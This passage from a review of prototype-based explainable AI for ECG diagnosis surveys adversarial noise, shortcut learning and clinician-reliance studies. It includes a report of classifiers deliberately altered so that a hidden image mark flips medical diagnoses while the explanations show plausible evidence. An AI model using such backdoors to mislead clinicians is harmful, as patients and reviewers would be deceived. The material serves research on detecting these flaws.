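Even if tests showed that the displayed match accounted for most of a diagnosis, and that the highlight marked exactly the second of signal the model had compared, the clinician would still have to work out what that signal and the prototype have in common. The similarity score does not show which features produced it, and these could include the patient's age or mains interference as well as the ST segment. If the clinician sees one likeness and the score depends on another, the explanation is misleading even though everything on the screen is true.

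### Noise and compression in photographs of birds

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) examined ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that most later prototype models follow. They argued that its explanations make sense to people only if the network rates two image patches as similar exactly when a person would. Two experiments showed that the network can rate patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look alike.

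In the noise experiment, the researchers started with photographs that the network classified correctly and prototypes that it matched sensibly, such as a head with a head. They then added faint noise, calculated to move the best match to another part of the image. The photograph looked the same to the eye and the network still named the right species, but it now matched the head prototype most strongly with the bird's stomach. The researchers tried this on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each, and counted a success if any of the five matches moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93% with another. Training the networks on deliberately altered photographs cut these figures to 34% and 27%, but also cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

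Noise like this does not arise by accident, so the experiment shows what is possible in the latent space rather than what happens in ordinary use. The compression experiment is closer to hospital conditions. The researchers heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, which left faint marks that people barely notice. The same thing might happen if pictures of different species came from different sources.

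When the researchers compressed the test photographs in the same way, the networks matched them closely with sensible prototypes. When they used the uncompressed originals, the similarity scores dropped sharply, and accuracy over all 200 species fell from 80–82% to 45–50%. The whole loss fell on the 100 species with compressed training pictures, because the photographs of the other 100 were identical in both tests. Accuracy on the affected species must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 points, which shows that the networks had relied heavily on the compression marks to recognise them.

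Someone rating the matches on the compressed photographs would have seen a wing beside a similar wing and found nothing wrong. Match ratings can reveal that a model pairs things no person would pair, but not that it relies on a similarity people can't see when a visible one is also present.

The effect of this artefact is fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers compressed a random half of the training pictures, regardless of species, accuracy was 75–78% whether or not the test pictures were compressed. On ordinary photographs, accuracy was within two percentage points of the standard networks' accuracy. The similarity scores also became much steadier, though they still varied somewhat. But a developer has to know which artefact to randomise, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that such flaws are harder to notice in medical images than in pictures of birds.

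### Good examples and poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, asked crowd workers to judge the output of seven methods. Six were prototype classifiers, including ProtoPNet. The seventh, ACE, was a baseline that finds recurring image parts but does not classify pictures. The pictures came from three collections, covering 200 bird species, 196 car models, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. Workers needed a perfect score on a qualifying test, and two of the ten questions in each batch checked their attention.

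In one task, the workers judged whether the marked region of a prototype showed a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. In another, they judged whether a prototype showed the same thing as the region matched with it in a new picture. They compared two methods at a time and could accept both or neither.

| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
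| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

Workers accepted less than half of each method's matches. Good prototypes did not guarantee good matches: ProtoTree ranked second for prototypes but fifth for matches. In a separate version of the match task, workers had to choose between two methods, and they chose TesNet 72% of the time. That result alone would not have shown that most of TesNet's matches were poor.

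Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to what training rewards. To classify a picture correctly, a network only needs to place it closer to a prototype of the right class than to any other prototype, and even the closest prototype can be very different from the picture. In an extreme case, TesNet sorted pictures into the seven animal groups with about 88% accuracy using one prototype per group, although the matched regions looked very different from their prototypes.

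The researchers also examined whether people could follow a whole decision from its ten best-matching prototypes. They first checked on the bird pictures how often those ten gave the same answer as the full set. The answers matched for most pictures with ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet. With ProtoPool, which shares its prototypes among species, only 12% of decisions stayed the same with ten prototypes, and 39% with 100 of its 202.

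They then chose pictures for which ten matches were enough and asked workers to guess the model's answer. The workers saw the ten matches with their relative scores and a code number in place of each class name. They guessed 96% of ProtoPNet's answers correctly and 49% of ProtoPool's. Yet workers had accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches as showing the same thing. They could probably guess the answer from the code number that appeared most often and with the highest scores, without seeing any likeness. Correctly predicting a model's output is therefore weak evidence that a person understands its comparisons.

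The percentages do not carry over to ECGs. Medical students found 83% of ProtoSSL's matches convincing, but a one-second ECG window usually contains a heartbeat recorded from the same twelve directions, so a match can hardly be as obviously wrong as a face paired with a paw. The students also saw only correct diagnoses of four distinctive conditions, whereas Davoodi and colleagues took the first pictures in each class's folder. Students might also find many random pairs of ECGs with left bundle branch block convincing. Including such pairs would show how much of the 83% is due to the model's choice of match.

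The training explanation does apply to ECG models, at least those trained on labels. ProtoECGNet's loss rewards the model for placing an ECG close to a prototype of the same diagnosis, but it has no term that measures whether a cardiologist would find the two similar.

### Recognising birds by their likeness to cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed in *Birds look like cars* that a prototype classifier can be accurate even when the examples it displays are unrelated to its task. They altered a recent prototype classifier for birds so that all its prototypes were pieces of car photographs. The best version identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. The smallest network's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

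This result makes sense because similarity scores to enough reference points can locate a picture in the latent space, whatever those points show. A surveyor can similarly fix the position of a house by measuring its distance from several church towers, even if all the towers are in the next town. This may also explain why ProtoSSL was about as accurate on EchoNext without requiring its reference ECGs to show the predicted disease.

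Some of the car matches look reasonable. The altered classifier matched one bird's eye with a headlight, and blue birds with blue cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn of confirmation bias, in which people who expect two pictures to be alike look for a shared feature and usually find one. Shared features should be even easier to find in ECGs, because any two heartbeats have a lot in common.

The researchers also altered classifiers of skin lesions and bone X-rays so that a small mark in the corner of an image would change the diagnosis. The mark changed it in 75% to 97% of the images, depending on the network and the type of alteration. The explanation could leave out the mark or show plausible evidence for the wrong answer. Reviewing the prototypes beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because none of the images used to display them contained the mark.

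Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". That seems too strong for a model nobody has tampered with, since projection at least ties each prototype to a real case of the right class. But their results do show that a model's accuracy is no evidence that its prototypes are meaningful.

### Shortcuts in ECG data

Ordinary training can produce a similar mismatch if the data contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but is not a sign of the disease. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* gives an example. If most of the training ECGs with atrial fibrillation have a similar heart rate, a model may learn the rate instead of the irregular rhythm.

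The recording device is a possible shortcut in PTB-XL, the ECG collection used for ProtoECGNet. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,888 of its ECGs from two devices used at the same site. Of the ECGs from one device, 82% were normal, compared with 29% from the other, so a model that recognised the device could use it to help predict the diagnosis. A simple classifier could identify the device from the encodings of ECGFounder, the general-purpose ECG model, with an AUROC of 0.96 even among ECGs with the same diagnosis.

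The encodings contain information about the recording device, but a diagnosis may not depend on it. To test whether it does, the researchers trained one diagnostic classifier on the encodings as they were and another with the data reweighted so that device and diagnosis were unrelated. They then reweighted the test ECGs to reverse the link between device and diagnosis. With ECGFounder's encodings, this lowered the ordinary classifier's AUROC by 0.023 more than the reweighted one's. With encodings from a smaller model, CLEF-Small, the extra loss was 0.060. For a pair of devices with nearly equal proportions of normal ECGs, the extra loss was practically zero.

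The cause may be differences in the patients more than in the electronics, because the hospital also used the two devices at different times and for different patients. A classifier given only age, sex and recording year had an extra loss of 0.061. Mussabayeva and colleagues did not test ProtoECGNet or ProtoSSL. ProtoSSL's unlabelled training might favour such features, because it rewards encodings that identify two recordings as coming from the same patient, and those recordings may often come from the same hospital or machine.

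A much stronger shortcut can dominate a network. Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, planted artefacts in PTB-XL so that each appeared in 98% of the ECGs with an infarction and 2% of the others. They trained a separate network on each version. The artefact alone could then reverse most of the network's infarction diagnoses:

| Planted artefact | Infarction diagnoses it could reverse |
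|---|---|
| Muscle filter, which removes fine detail above about 20 cycles per second | 75% |
| Mains hum | 81% |
| Calibration pulse at the start of the recording | 91% |

On new ECGs where the artefact appeared at random, the AUROC for infarction was only 0.67 to 0.69. Natural shortcuts will rarely be this strong, so the experiment shows what a network can learn from such data but not how often this happens.

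Varam and colleagues also tested the effect of a common mistake in electrode placement. Swapping the two arm electrodes turns lead I upside down and exchanges several other leads. A network trained on PTB-XL classified 99% of normal ECGs with this swap as abnormal. A network could learn to use the swap as a diagnostic shortcut if staff on one ward made the mistake more often and that ward's patients tended to have the same disease.

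Shortcuts can also enter when researchers combine collections. *CardioRAG* (2025) describes a system that detects Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, partly by retrieving similar past cases. Its confirmed positive cases are Brazilian ECGs with 400 readings per second, while its negative controls are European ECGs from PTB-XL with 500. Features that reveal where an ECG came from could therefore help the system separate positive cases from controls, and could affect which past cases it retrieves. A third collection, of Brazilian patients with and without reported Chagas disease, weakens this link between origin and diagnosis. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (2025) describes a public competition that used the same three collections for training. Its hidden test data included Brazilian patients with both positive and negative blood tests, so a model that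 relied mainly on where an ECG came from should do badly on them.

*A Wearable ECG Device for Differentiating Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (2026) compared two causes of thickened heart muscle, using digital recordings for one group of patients and scanned paper ECGs for the other. The researchers recognised that a model could separate the groups by recording format instead of disease, and ran some of the digital recordings through simulated printing and scanning to check for this.

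A pacemaker usually leaves sharp spikes in the trace. People with pacemakers often have other heart disease, so a model could use the spikes as a cue for that disease. A clinician would probably notice the spikes in a displayed example.

Age and sex are much harder to see. Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, trained a network to distinguish men from women with 89% accuracy, a task they call nearly impossible for cardiologists. Heat maps highlighted the QRS, particularly the downslope of its main peak. But predicting sex from the duration of the QRS and the heights and timing of its waves was only 73% accurate, so knowing which part of the ECG the network relied on was not enough to identify the information it used.

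In *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025), ten models predicted sex from ECGs with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93, and age with average errors of about 8 to 11 years, compared with 15 years for a simple baseline. Age is a risk factor for infarction, so a classifier that uses it may be more accurate. But a similarity score that partly reflected age would mislead a clinician who took a high score to mean that the ST segments were alike.

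Not every dataset contains these shortcuts. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* reports an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing, for predicting infarction from the ECG machine's location, software version and cart number alone. Pretraining networks to predict age and sex also improved the detection of infarction. The improvement remained when the researchers supplied age and sex directly, so it did not come merely from inferring them.

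### A match that rests on a filter

Suppose a specialist heart attack centre supplied most of the infarction ECGs in a training set, and its machines applied the muscle filter while the other hospitals' machines did not. Most of the infarction ECGs would then have both a raised ST segment and an unusually smooth trace, and the model could learn to use either feature to tell them from the rest.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let each vector have only two numbers, one for ST elevation and one for smoothness. The infarction prototype comes from the specialist centre and is (3, 4). The model compares new ECGs with it by the cosine:

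| New ECG | Vector | Cosine with the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Raised ST segment, filtered | (3, 4) | 1.0 |
| Normal ST segment, filtered | (0, 4) | 0.8 |
| Raised ST segment, not filtered | (3, 0) | 0.6 |

A filtered ECG without ST elevation scores higher than an unfiltered one with it. Even in a perfect match, where the dot product is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, the smoothness produced by filtering contributes 16, or 64%, and the infarction contributes 9.

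When the patient's ECG has ST elevation and has been filtered, the clinician sees ST elevation in the same leads of that ECG and the prototype. The prototype comes from a real patient with an infarction and the diagnosis is right, so the clinician would naturally conclude that the model is good at recognising ST elevation. Nothing on the screen would contradict this. The smoothness caused by filtering is visible in principle, but it looks like a clean recording, and reviewers might give it a high score for clarity. ECG printouts often show the filter setting, but a display redrawn from the stored signal may leave it out.

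When the trace is filtered but the ST segment is normal, the model may raise a false alarm. The prototype is useful here because the clinician can see that its ST segment is raised and the patient's is not. When the patient has an infarction but the trace is unfiltered, the low score may cause the model to miss it. The clinician then gets no infarction alarm and probably sees no infarction match to question.

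The displayed example therefore gives the clinician a good chance of noticing the shortcut only when the shortcut causes a false alarm. The student study of ProtoSSL left out such cases.

A different filter could cause the clinician and the model to rely on the same likeness and both be wrong about the heart. Some filters that remove slow drift from the baseline also distort the ST segment and can make it look raised.

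Developers could detect the muscle-filter shortcut by repeating the compression experiment on ECGs. They would apply the filter to unfiltered recordings and recompute the similarity scores. In the example, the infarction ECG's score would rise from 0.6 to 1.0 although its ST segment had hardly changed.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

Prototypes can also help people find shortcuts. Baniecki and Biecek, despite their criticism, cite a 2023 study in which Nauta and colleagues applied a prototype network called PIP-Net to skin lesions and bone X-rays. Some prototypes revealed problems in the data, such as unwanted text on X-rays, and the researchers showed that a person could correct the model by switching off those prototypes.

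Other researchers have built tools for this kind of correction. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier approach that required people to mark irrelevant areas in the pictures. With a later tool, ProtoPDebug, users see where each prototype matches in a few pictures and judge the prototype as a whole. This takes less work because one judgement can apply to every picture that the prototype matches.

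These methods suit shortcuts that a person can see and point to. In ECGs, these would include pacing spikes, a calibration pulse and perhaps swapped arm electrodes. A filter affects the entire trace, and the signs of a patient's sex may be too subtle for any reader to recognise.

Each prototype comes from a particular recording, so a developer can look up its hospital, machine and date, even when the trace looks normal. Suppose half the infarction ECGs in a training set came from one specialist centre, but all 18 infarction prototypes did. If the prototypes were drawn independently, the probability of this would be 1 in 2¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000. They aren't, but the pattern would still be a good reason to test whether the model is using the centre as a shortcut. An ordinary heat map doesn't give the developer a list of source recordings to check.

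Switching off a prototype might not remove a shortcut from an ECG model, because the network would still encode smoothness and the remaining infarction prototypes could carry the same information. Mussabayeva and colleagues instead removed from the encodings the direction most closely associated with the recording device. For ECGFounder, this cut the dependence on the device by 91% and lowered the diagnostic AUROC by only 0.004. For CLEF-Small, it cut the dependence by 63% but lowered the AUROC by 0.039, because the direction also carried information about the diagnosis.

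Developers can also find shortcuts without prototypes. Varam and colleagues gave their faulty networks to Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model. They told it that the networks performed worse at a second hospital, especially for infarction, and that relying on anything in the recording that did not come from the heart was a defect. This was a substantial hint, but they did not name the cause. Using test runs and 500 labelled ECGs, Claude identified all three artefacts and reported none in a network that had none. After it edited the networks' weights, the artefacts could reverse at most 2% of infarction diagnoses, and the AUROC rose to between 0.84 and 0.86. The researchers ran each case only once, and strong planted artefacts are probably easier to find than natural ones. Still, prototypes should be compared with methods like this as a way of checking a model.

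### Saying in what respect two ECGs are alike

A prototype display would be more informative if it showed which features produced the match. Michalski and colleagues describe a network called LucidPPN that separates colour from other visual features, so a reader can see how far a match between two birds depends on colour. An ECG model could similarly compute separate scores for the shape of the waves, their timing and the fine texture of the trace. In the filter example, a high texture score would show the clinician that much of the match had nothing to do with the ST segment.

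Michalski and colleagues' method, YoursProtoP, splits prototypes that mix several features, such as a bird's head and its throat. It looks for prototypes whose best matches fall into distinct groups, copies each of these prototypes, and trains each copy on one group, with help from users. The researchers report that this made the prototypes more consistent without lowering accuracy. The method would probably not solve the filter problem, though, because if nearly all of a prototype's best matches show both ST elevation and smoothing, there are no separate groups to train copies on.

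Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models, which first estimate named features and then base the diagnosis on them. For an ECG, the features might include "ST elevation in V2" and "wide QRS". Readers then know what each number is supposed to mean, but the developers usually need training data labelled with those features. The name also doesn't guarantee that the output measures that feature. If ST elevation and smoothing nearly always occur together in the training data, the output called "ST elevation" could depend on the smoothing.

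With ECGs, software could also measure both segments and list their ST heights and QRS widths side by side. Hicks and colleagues trained a network to make such measurements, and it was typically within 3 to 4 milliseconds of the reference values for the main intervals. The list would show how the two segments are alike, but not which of those similarities the model used.

A developer could test this by changing one feature of the new ECG at a time and recomputing its similarity to the prototype. Suppose lowering the ST segments to the baseline reduces the score from 9.1 to 4.0, while smoothing the trace reduces it only to 9.0. The match then depends strongly on ST elevation and hardly at all on smoothness. If smoothing caused the large drop instead, and lowering the ST segments the small one, a clinician should not take the match as evidence of an infarction. The alterations would have to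 look realistic, for the same reason as in deletion tests, and the test would miss any feature that nobody thought to alter.

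## How seeing similar cases changes clinicians' decisions

Showing a clinician a similar ECG helps the patient only if it leads to a better decision. Even when the match depends on the right feature of the ECG, the clinician may ignore it or read too much into it. Researchers therefore have to compare what clinicians decide with and without the examples.

### Trust, reliance and average accuracy

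Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a program will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is a behaviour, measured by how much the program's output changes a person's decisions.

Clinicians' trust in a reading does not always match its influence on their decisions. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most of the clinicians said they did not trust the readings that ECG machines print. One called them "wildly inaccurate", and several remembered teachers telling them to ignore such readings. A clinician who distrusts these readings may still look less carefully for an infarction when the printout reads "normal ECG".

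Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. An explanation that only makes a program more persuasive reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, whereas one that helps clinicians tell correct outputs from wrong ones can reduce both.

Average accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a program reads 100 ECGs and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A clinician who accepts an output adopts it as the diagnosis. For simplicity, a clinician who rejects a right output makes a wrong diagnosis, and one who rejects a wrong output makes the right diagnosis. All the figures in this table are invented:

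| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 64 | 72 | 68 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct diagnoses, of 100 | 76 | 80 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of correct diagnoses from 76 to 80, but it also raises the number of the program's mistakes that the clinician adopts from 8 to 12. A study that measured only accuracy would miss this harm. If the four extra mistakes are missed heart attacks and the eight newly correct diagnoses are minor conduction delays, the patients are worse off. The clinician is also no more accurate than someone who accepts every output without looking at the ECG.

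The persuasive explanation raises clinicians' accuracy when the program is right more than two-thirds of the time, because clinicians gain one correct diagnosis for every ten right outputs and lose one for every five wrong outputs. The same explanation would therefore get a favourable result in a study of easy ECGs and might get an unfavourable one in a study of very hard ECGs.

### Wrong computer readings of ECGs

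ECG machines have printed suggested diagnoses for decades, so there is good evidence of how doctors respond to wrong ones. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, tested 30 doctors in specialist training at a Czech university hospital, 15 in cardiology and 15 in other branches of internal medicine. Each doctor read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round, the ECGs had no suggested diagnosis. In another, each had one suggestion, and the researchers deliberately made half of these wrong. In the last round, each had four suggestions, one of which was right.

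When a single suggestion was right, the cardiology trainees accepted it 89.6% of the time and the other doctors 87.5%. When it was wrong, the trainees accepted it 30.7% of the time and the other doctors 42.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups accepted wrong suggestions less often than right ones, but wrong suggestions still made them less accurate than they were with no suggestion.

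Some doctors who accept a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake alone, so accepting it may not be a result of reliance. An experiment by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), which Novotny and colleagues cite, allows for this because it asked 30 residents to interpret 23 ECGs with and without the computer's reading. When the computer was wrong, seeing its reading roughly doubled how often residents made the same mistake, from about a third of the time to about two-thirds.

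The wrong suggestions also lowered the confidence of cardiology trainees who resisted them. Trainees who diagnosed an ECG correctly rated their confidence at 8.40 out of 10 when the suggestion was right and 7.76 when it was wrong. Overall, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The cardiology trainees were more confident than the other doctors even when their readings were dangerously wrong, which the researchers defined as likely to lead to missed or harmful treatment.

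The Czech doctors had good reason to become suspicious, because half of the suggestions were wrong. A clinician who uses an accurate program every day sees few errors and may check less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues first built up the participants' confidence. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with gradings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten gradings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

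| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists graded more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. The drops in accuracy are measured against cases with right suggestions, so they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. A wrong mammogram grade may also be easier to accept than a wrong ECG diagnosis if it is only one step from the right grade.

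A wrong computer reading can change the treatment clinicians recommend without changing their diagnosis. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes an experiment in which residents saw one ECG, either with or without an erroneous computer reading. The reading had no measurable effect on how they interpreted the ECG. Yet 30% of those who saw the computer reading recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through a narrowed or blocked artery, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who had concluded that the heart was short of blood, the figures were 54% and 25%. Perhaps a computer reading that matched their own made them confident enough to act. The experiment used only one ECG, but it gives researchers a reason to record clinicians' treatment decisions as well as their interpretations of the ECG.

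Similar errors affect real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports on 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECGs a computer had labelled as showing one of these two rhythm disorders. The label was wrong for 89 patients, and doctors failed to correct it for 36 of them (40%). Twelve patients inappropriately received anticoagulants, which prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation but can cause serious bleeding.

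According to *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, physicians changed about 30% of the automated readings for 159,630 ECGs. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The low rate in the least experienced group fits the idea that they rely more on the machine, but the rate in the most senior group is nearly as low. A low rate can also mean that the readings were good, so it does not by itself show over-reliance.

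The readings in these ECG studies gave only a diagnosis. Adding a past patient's ECG could help clinicians catch a wrong reading by giving them something to check it against, but it could also make the wrong reading more convincing by appearing to support it.

### The EEG trial

The most encouraging result for prototype explanations comes from a trial with brain recordings (EEGs). *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the EEG model whose similarity formula ProtoECGNet uses. Eight people completed the trial, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert.

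Each person classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, as a seizure, one of four seizure-like patterns, or something else. One group had the model's help only in the first session and the other only in the second. When they had help, they saw a prototype beside the new recording and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for the six categories.

Average accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% with it, and all eight users improved. On seizure recordings, accuracy rose from 45% to 65%. Users put 13% of seizures in the "other" category, which includes normal recordings, down from 25% without help. Missed seizures can lead to brain injury, so these gains would be valuable in an intensive care unit.

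The trial does not show how much the prototypes contributed, because users always saw them together with the probabilities and no group saw the probabilities alone. Someone who could not read EEGs could have ignored the prototype and chosen the category with the highest probability. The version in the trial showed only one prototype. The full interface described earlier, which shows three prototypes and the points each one adds, might have given users more to reason with.

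The main results also combine recordings that the model classified correctly with those it got wrong, so they don't show whether users adopted its mistakes. Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which experts largely agreed. This gave them reliable answers to score against, but probably left out many of the ambiguous recordings on which a model is most likely to be wrong. A test on easier cases favours any explanation that makes users accept more of the model's outputs, as in the invented example.

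Two users also chose the same category more often with the model (62% of the time) than without it (47%). Some of this increase comes from both users being right more often, but two people who follow the same model will also agree on its mistakes. A second opinion is therefore a weaker check than it seems if both doctors have consulted the model.

All seven users who answered a survey thought they had become better at recognising EEG patterns after the session with the model, but only three thought so after the session without it. Labelled examples may well teach people what the patterns look like, but researchers would need to test users without help afterwards to establish this. The group that had help first did read the recordings unaided two weeks later, but with eight people, the comparison could detect only a very large effect.

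### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues included the comparison that the EEG trial lacked. Their ten participants, nine sonographers and an obstetrician in training, estimated a fetus's age from ultrasound images of its head. They judged 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart. At the first stage they saw only the image, at the second they also saw the model's prediction, and at the third they also saw an explanation.

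The model, an adapted ProtoPNet, predicted a range of about two weeks and explained its prediction with heat maps and similar regions from training images. The researchers removed the model's smallest weights so that four prototypes would account for an average of 80% of its reasoning instead of 42%. The participants therefore saw most of what produced each prediction, but a reader who sees only ProtoECGNet's best match may not.

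| What participants saw | Average error | Estimates within the model's range | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| Image and prediction | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| Image, prediction and explanation | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

The prediction accounted for most of the improvement. Adding explanations reduced the error by a further 1.4 days on average, but this could easily be due to chance. The paper lists the change in error for each of the ten participants, and a standard paired calculation from these gives a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the explanations might have brought a useful benefit or a small harm. The explanation stage also always came last, so practice may account for some of the change.

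The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, lower than the participants' average at any stage, so they would have done better on average by copying it. Under-reliance was the larger problem in this study, about twice as common as over-reliance at the third stage. An explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the model would have improved their estimates without helping them recognise its errors.

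To measure reliance, the researchers used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − later estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model predicts 220, and the sonographer then changes the estimate to 215, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the sonographer kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the model's prediction. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, but this difference could again be due to chance.

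The weight of advice doesn't distinguish good reliance from bad, so Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first one. If it was, moving towards the model's estimate counted as appropriate. If not, the appropriate response was to keep the first estimate or move further from the model's. By this measure, participants behaved appropriately for 65.8% of images with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, which was also not a significant change.

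These percentages overstate how much participants relied on the model. Any movement towards the model's estimate counts as reliance, even by a single day, and people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. A participant whose second estimate was equally likely to move towards the model's or away from it would score about 50%.

The averages also conceal large differences between the participants. With explanations, six of them became more accurate and four became less accurate. Five of the ten illustrate the range:

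| Participant | Change in average error | Agreement with the model, before and after | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 days better | 49%, then 98% | They improved trust and understanding |
| 1 | 7.1 days better | About a third at both stages | They showed where to look but were sometimes "completely off" |
| 6 | 0.4 days worse | 100% at both stages | Proof of accuracy would be explanation enough |
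| 8 | 4.4 days worse | 97%, then 69% | They reduced interest in the model's opinion |
| 9 | 4.6 days worse | Not given separately | They were interesting |

Participants 0 and 8 reacted in opposite ways to the same explanations. Each participant's accuracy rose or fell with how often they agreed with the model, which was better at the task than they were. Participant 1 improved as much as participant 0 but still disagreed with the model on most images, perhaps because they used the highlighted regions to improve their own estimates.

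Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (correlation 0.74). The researchers think this suggests that people knew when explanations were helping them. But they also cite a study of prescribing in which doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not predict how much it influenced them, so ratings are not a reliable substitute for measuring decisions. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, though with ten participants the study could have detected only a very strong predictor.

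Explanations did not increase trust. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although neither change was statistically significant. Participants did become slightly more confident in their own estimates. Over the whole study, their average comfort with the idea of using such programs in their practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5.

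This may be partly because the task was unfamiliar. Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the head and comparing the result with a growth chart, so none of them was an expert at doing it by eye. Cardiologists are used to comparing ECGs, so they would probably gain less from the model's prediction than the sonographers did, but they would be better able to judge whether an example was relevant.

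### When an example makes a mistake look reasonable

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including those of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with nearly 1,000 members of the general public. The explanations led participants to trust predictions even when they were wrong, and participants could not reliably use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

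In *Play MNIST for Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) report two experiments with 349 people and a program that recognises handwritten digits. Some participants saw only the program's answers, while others also saw similar digits from its training data. Those who saw the examples judged the program's mistakes to be more correct.

If someone writes a 4 with a nearly closed top, the program may read it as a 9 and show several badly written 9s that look much the same. The examples are accurate evidence that the mistake is understandable, which is useful to a developer who wants to know why the program failed. But they also make the wrong answer look better to a bank that has to read the amount on a cheque.

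Similar cases can also mislead clinicians when an ECG is ambiguous. Many healthy young men have slightly raised ST segments in the chest leads, and some real infarctions raise them only slightly. If the program mistakes a healthy man's ECG for an infarction, its best match may be a mild infarction whose ECG looks like his. The clinician will find the match convincing because the traces look alike, but the slight ST elevation they share does not distinguish healthy men from those having an infarction.

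Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse. Judging from the description, those explanations were not case-based, and a doctor choosing a drug has no ECG trace to compare with an earlier one. The finding therefore supports a general concern about explanations more than a specific one about prototypes.

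### When an example exposes a mistake

Examples can also help people reject wrong outputs. Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, asked people to think aloud while they used AI predictions in two tasks. Explanations that listed the important features increased over-reliance, and people who saw them made worse decisions than people who saw similar examples. The researchers attribute the difference to how people could apply their own intuition to the explanations and override the prediction.

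This is compatible with the digit experiment. Someone who sees an example can notice that it differs from the new case in a way that matters, or that similar past cases had different outcomes. They can notice neither when the examples are digits that resemble the misread one and are all labeled with the program's answer. An example is therefore more likely to expose a mistake when it includes information that could count against the output.

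ProtoECGNet's published explanations show the best match for the predicted diagnosis, so they give clinicians little evidence against that diagnosis. A contrasting case would add some. Suppose the program predicts an anterior infarction for a patient who really has left bundle branch block, which can raise the ST segment in the same leads. If the clinician sees only an infarction prototype, the patient's raised ST segments seem to confirm the prediction. If the program also shows its best match for left bundle branch block, the clinician can see that the patient's QRS is wide, as it is in that example but not in the infarction prototype.

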